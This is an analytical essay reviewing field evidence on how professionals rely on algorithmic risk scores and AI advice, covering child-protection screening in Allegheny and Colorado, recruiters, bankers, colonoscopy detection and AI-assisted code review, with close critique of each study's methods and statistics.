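Child protection agencies in the United States receive far more reports of abuse and neglect than they can investigate. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which families to visit. Since August 2016, they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, based on records of the family's past contact with public services. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is high enough, the screen labels the case a mandatory investigation, and workers need a supervisor's approval to close it.

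After the launch, the county discovered that some database queries supplying the tool's data had returned zero when they should have returned a count, so workers sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. The data cover 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, before and after the launch.

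Workers investigated 66% of all cases that the screen showed as mandatory. Some of these were wrongly flagged, meaning that the correct score would not have made them mandatory, and workers still investigated 57% of those. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that workers were more likely to overrule a mandatory flag when it was wrong. The gap in investigation rates between correctly and wrongly flagged cases must be larger than 9 percentage points, because the 66% includes the wrongly flagged ones.

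These figures don't show that workers noticed the errors. Suppose workers never looked at the score and, relying only on the phone call and the family's records, investigated 70% of high-risk families and 50% of the others. They would then investigate 70% of correctly flagged cases and 50% of wrongly flagged ones, which would look as if they had caught the tool's mistakes. To measure the influence of a wrong flag, researchers need to compare families with the same correct score who differ only in what the screen showed.

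De-Arteaga and colleagues made one comparison of this kind, among families whose correct score would have made an investigation mandatory. Workers investigated these families at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. This is better evidence that workers compensated for the tool's errors. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the rest. They compensated less clearly for scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

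However, workers investigated 58% of the families who would have qualified as mandatory before the tool was launched, and 71% of such families afterwards. If the displayed score hardly mattered for these families, it is unclear why the rate rose after the launch. Badly wrong scores may have been too rare for their effect to show, or the launch may have changed how workers treated high-risk families in general.

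The fault also did not affect families at random. A false zero matters only for families who have something in that part of their records, so families with wrong scores had different histories from the rest. Other mismatches arose because information about a case changes over time. For example, the agency may now suspect a different person of the abuse than it did when the call came in. The recalculated score may therefore contain information that the tool could not have had, although De-Arteaga and colleagues expect this to have had little effect on the scores.

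A "correct" score is only the one the model was meant to display, and it could still be wrong about the child. De-Arteaga and colleagues checked the correct scores against what happened after an investigation. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the agency offered services to more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests workers were right to worry about the families whose scores were too low. But the outcome exists only for families that workers chose to investigate, so we can't use it to tell how many children they missed.

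De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers succeeded because they could still open the original records, which were correct, and had years of practice making these decisions without a score. Workers who start after the launch will not have that practice, and the study can't show how they would handle a similar fault.

### Randomised trials in child protection

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested a similar tool in a large Colorado county, this time with random assignment. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report and decided together whether to investigate. For a random half of the households, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would be removed from home within two years. For the others, the screen showed no score. Households stayed in the same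 group if they were reported again.

Grimon and Mills mention an earlier trial by Fitzpatrick and colleagues that randomised days and teams instead of households. A family that came back could therefore switch groups, which made long-term effects on children hard to measure.

The Colorado trial also solved the problem of unseen outcomes. An agency's own findings mostly cover the families it investigates. Grimon and Mills instead linked the children to statewide hospital records, which cover them whether or not a social worker visited. They combined six types of hospital visit that can indicate abuse or neglect, such as visits for injuries or drug exposure, into an index of harm.

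| Outcome | Effect of access to the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Harm index | −0.050 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Urgent hospital admissions | −13% | 0.112 |
| Admissions with an injury | −21% | 0.068 |
| Visits related to drugs or alcohol | −44% | 0.063 |
| Visits with a diagnosis of maltreatment | −16% | 0.585 |

This is some of the best evidence that an algorithm can help professionals protect people, but it is not overwhelming. The 95% confidence interval for injuries runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. An earlier version of the paper by Grimon and Mills put the fall at 29%. The index is only just significant, and they had registered its six parts in advance but not a way to combine them. Counting each harmful visit once instead gives a fall of 13%, with a p-value of 0.100. Still, all six parts moved in the same direction. A separate check also supports the result.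 In 11% of the households assigned to have a score, a temporary failure kept the team from seeing it, and the children in those households did no better than children in the control group.

The trial is unusual in how the score helped. Teams did not investigate more families overall or more families with high scores, but they seem to have chosen better, investigating more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those who did not. A researcher who measured reliance by agreement with the algorithm would have concluded that the teams ignored it.

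The score summarised a family's history but left out the new allegation, which the team had read aloud, and this omission may explain the result. Grimon and Mills analysed the teams' notes and suggest that the score saved workers from searching old records and drew their attention to what had changed in the family. This is plausible, but nobody randomised what the teams discussed. The notes also show that teams looked at the score in at least 73% of cases, so the estimates measure the effect of having access to it, not of using it every time.

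Because teams handled families with and without scores, the control group may not show what would have happened without the tool. An agency can visit only so many families a day, so choosing to visit one family because of its score might mean not visiting another, which would exaggerate the tool's benefit. Workers might also have applied what they learned from the scores to families without one, which would hide part of the benefit. Grimon and Mills found no sign that children in the control group did worse on days when more families had scores, but the confidence intervals are wide.

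Results for racial groups are less certain still. Without the score, teams investigated low-risk Black children far more often than other low-risk children. With the score, this gap largely disappeared, but the trial included only 170 Black children. The score also appeared to reduce differences in harm between advantaged and disadvantaged groups. Earlier drafts reported a highly significant joint test of this, but Grimon and Mills later traced that result to a software error and withdrew it. The corrected differences are not statistically significant.

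*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo) reports another randomised trial, with 4,752 children over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors decided which cases needed closer attention, using either the usual records alone or those records and a risk score. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children with the highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment.

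Supervisors in Northampton County therefore acted on high scores, whereas teams in Colorado did not investigate more of the high-scoring families. Both trials found benefits, so neither pattern is clearly the right way to use a score. However, the outcome measures differ in quality. A new report depends on someone noticing a problem and calling. Grimon and Mills consider such reports a noisy measure of children's welfare, and they found no clear effect on them in their own trial. Children in foster care also live with different adults, which may change who reports on them.

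### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua's study of 181 recruiters is the best-known field evidence that good AI can make professionals careless. Its setting was partly artificial. The recruiters were real freelancers working at their usual rates, but Dell'Acqua built the 44 job applications from an international survey of adult skills, and no one was hired. Recruiters could earn up to $20 extra for accuracy.

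Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to an AI that was always right, one that was 85% accurate, one that was 75% accurate, or no AI. All recruiters practised on 12 applications with feedback, and the analysis uses the remaining 32. It excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, but Dell'Acqua reports similar results with them included.

Recruiters with AI of either quality made more accurate decisions on average than those without it. Popular accounts sometimes state the opposite. In an excerpt in Big Think, the business professor Ethan Mollick writes that recruiters with high-quality AI did worse than those with "low-quality AI or no AI at all". The evidence that they did worse than recruiters with low-quality AI is weak, because the difference was significant only on the measure that included confidence. They did not do worse than recruiters without AI, as the accuracy rates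 that Collins calculated also show.

Dell'Acqua also tried to show that recruiters with the better AI performed worse because they followed its advice more often. The analysis uses the random assignment to better or worse AI as an *instrument*, a source of random variation in how often recruiters followed the advice. This works only if the AI's quality affects performance solely through how often recruiters follow it. But a better AI also gives better advice, and it may change how hard recruiters think even when they reject that advice. The estimate therefore mixes these effects and can't isolate the harm from following the advice more often.

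Another finding is that the benefit of the worse AI came mainly from experienced recruiters, who improved on its advice. This could matter for deciding who should oversee an AI system. But 72% of the recruiters described themselves as experienced, which leaves only about 12 inexperienced ones in each of the four groups. Differences between such small numbers of people can easily arise by chance.

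### Bankers and their customers

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, followed AI advice through two stages at a large German savings bank. In the first, 27 bankers judged whether customers should invest in personal loans to strangers. Each banker rated ten loans from a pool of 24, saw an AI system's risk estimate and then gave a final recommendation. The loans were real and had already ended, so the researchers knew which borrowers had paid. This removes the problem of unseen outcomes, but the bankers' advice could not affect those loans.

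The bankers moved closer to the AI's estimates after seeing them, and their final recommendations agreed with the AI's 70% of the time. Those recommendations were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.23). Yang and colleagues conclude from this that giving bankers the final say did not compromise the quality of the advice. But a study of 27 people can easily miss a real loss of accuracy, and the reported figures imply a confidence interval from about 8 points worse to 2 points better.

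These figures also suggest how often the bankers were right to override the AI. Each recommendation was either to invest or not, so whenever a banker and the AI disagreed, one of them was right. If the bankers disagreed with 30% of the AI's recommendations and were 3 points less accurate than the AI, they were right in about 45% of the disagreements (13.5 points gained and 16.5 lost), close to the 50% expected by chance.

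The bankers' record is much poorer than that of the Colorado social workers, perhaps because the bankers had no information that the AI lacked. They saw the same seven facts about each loan that the AI used, and they never met the borrowers, so they could add only their own way of weighing those facts. The social workers knew about the new allegation, which was not in the algorithm's data. People who review AI output have much less chance of correcting it when they have no further information.

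In the second stage, customers visiting two branches received money to invest in ten of the loans. They made a first choice, saw advice and then made a final choice. The source of the advice was randomly assigned: the AI alone, a banker working with the AI, or a banker working with the AI whom the bank presented simply as a banker. Customers followed advice from a banker with AI more closely than advice from the AI alone, especially for riskier loans. Knowing that the banker had used AI made no significant difference.

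The advice differed in wording as well as source. The banker and the AI gave different risk ratings for six of the ten loans and different recommendations for two. Yang and colleagues adjust for these differences, but an experiment with identical advice would have been cleaner. They ran a further online experiment to look for the cause. A human adviser seems to have made customers feel more comfortable following the advice, though they did not expect the banker to improve it.

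This matters for policies that rely on a human in the loop, because a human reviewer can increase other people's reliance on AI output without making it more accurate. In this experiment, following the advice more closely earned customers more money, because both sources were right on seven of the ten loans. If the advice had been poor, following it more closely would have cost them money.

A European Commission experiment also studied hiring and lending, with 1,411 human-resources and banking staff taking part outside their normal jobs. They agreed with the AI's recommendations roughly 55% of the time. This figure alone doesn't show whether they followed the AI or ignored it, though accounts have described it both ways. If staff would have made the AI's choice in 50% of cases without seeing its recommendations, the recommendations raised agreement by about 5 percentage points. If they would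 have made it in 40% of cases, the increase was about 15 points, and if they would have made it in 60%, the recommendations lowered agreement.

### Before and after AI arrives

Many organisations introduce AI for everyone at once, so researchers have to compare the same workplace before and after. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) did this at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to point out possible growths in the bowel during colonoscopies. They looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

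One explanation is that doctors had come to depend on the AI and lost some of their own skill or attention. This would be what Wang and Baiocchi call a skilling effect, and it would be serious because missed adenomas can turn into cancer. But the confidence interval accounts only for chance variation between patients, not for other changes over the same period, such as a heavier workload or a different mix of patients. A comparison with centres that had not introduced AI would show whether detection was falling there too. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to give AI to some doctors at random, take it away after a few months and compare these doctors with others who had never used it.

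*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 software developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Code changes per developer doubled, and the share later reversed did not rise. This does not necessarily mean that developers were still catching the AI's mistakes.

But a reversal happens only when somebody notices a fault and chooses to undo the whole change. Suppose that before AI, 4% of changes contained a serious fault, and colleagues noticed half of these and reversed them, which was 2% of all changes. With twice as much code to review, the share of faulty changes might rise to 8% while colleagues notice only a quarter of them. They would still reverse 2% of changes, but the share with an unnoticed fault would have tripled from 2% to 6%. Developers may also fix a fault with a new change instead of reversing the old one. An agency's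 records on the families it investigates have the same weakness, because a missed error is recorded the same way as a correct decision.

The study also can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of the order to double output, because people under pressure to produce more might review less carefully with any tool.

### What field experiments randomise

The court trial and both child protection trials randomised access to an algorithm. They show whether a score changes decisions and, in Colorado, whether it helps children. They did not test whether an explanation, a warning or training would make professionals use the score better. Dell'Acqua randomised the quality of the AI, Yang and colleagues randomised where the customers' advice came from, and Anthropic's trial of analysts randomised what the agent recommended. The MIT Solve experiment came closest to testing a reliance intervention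 on real work, because it randomised whether GPT-4's recommendations included a written rationale.

This gap makes it harder to interpret trials that find no benefit. Wang and Baiocchi point out that an algorithm affects patients or defendants only through the person who uses it. A disappointing result may therefore mean that the advice was useless, or that the tool presented good advice badly. The Dane County trial can't show which, because every printout had the same format.

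Testing an intervention in such a trial would take many more cases. With 1,891 cases, the Dane County trial could estimate the tool's effect on agreement with a standard error of 2.0 percentage points. That gave it about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 5.6 points, the size of the effect that access to the tool had. If a warning halved that effect, the change would be 2.8 points. A trial in which the judge always sees the tool, with or without the warning, would need four times as many cases, or about 7,600, to have the same chance of detecting that change. The 1,891 cases came from the first year of the trial, so the county would need about four years.

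A change in agreement would also be weak evidence about discrimination. Measuring discrimination requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, and in a courtroom researchers can know this only for people whom the judge releases. Hospitals and banks are better places for such trials, because researchers can often learn the right answer from a later diagnosis or a missed payment, whatever the professional decided.
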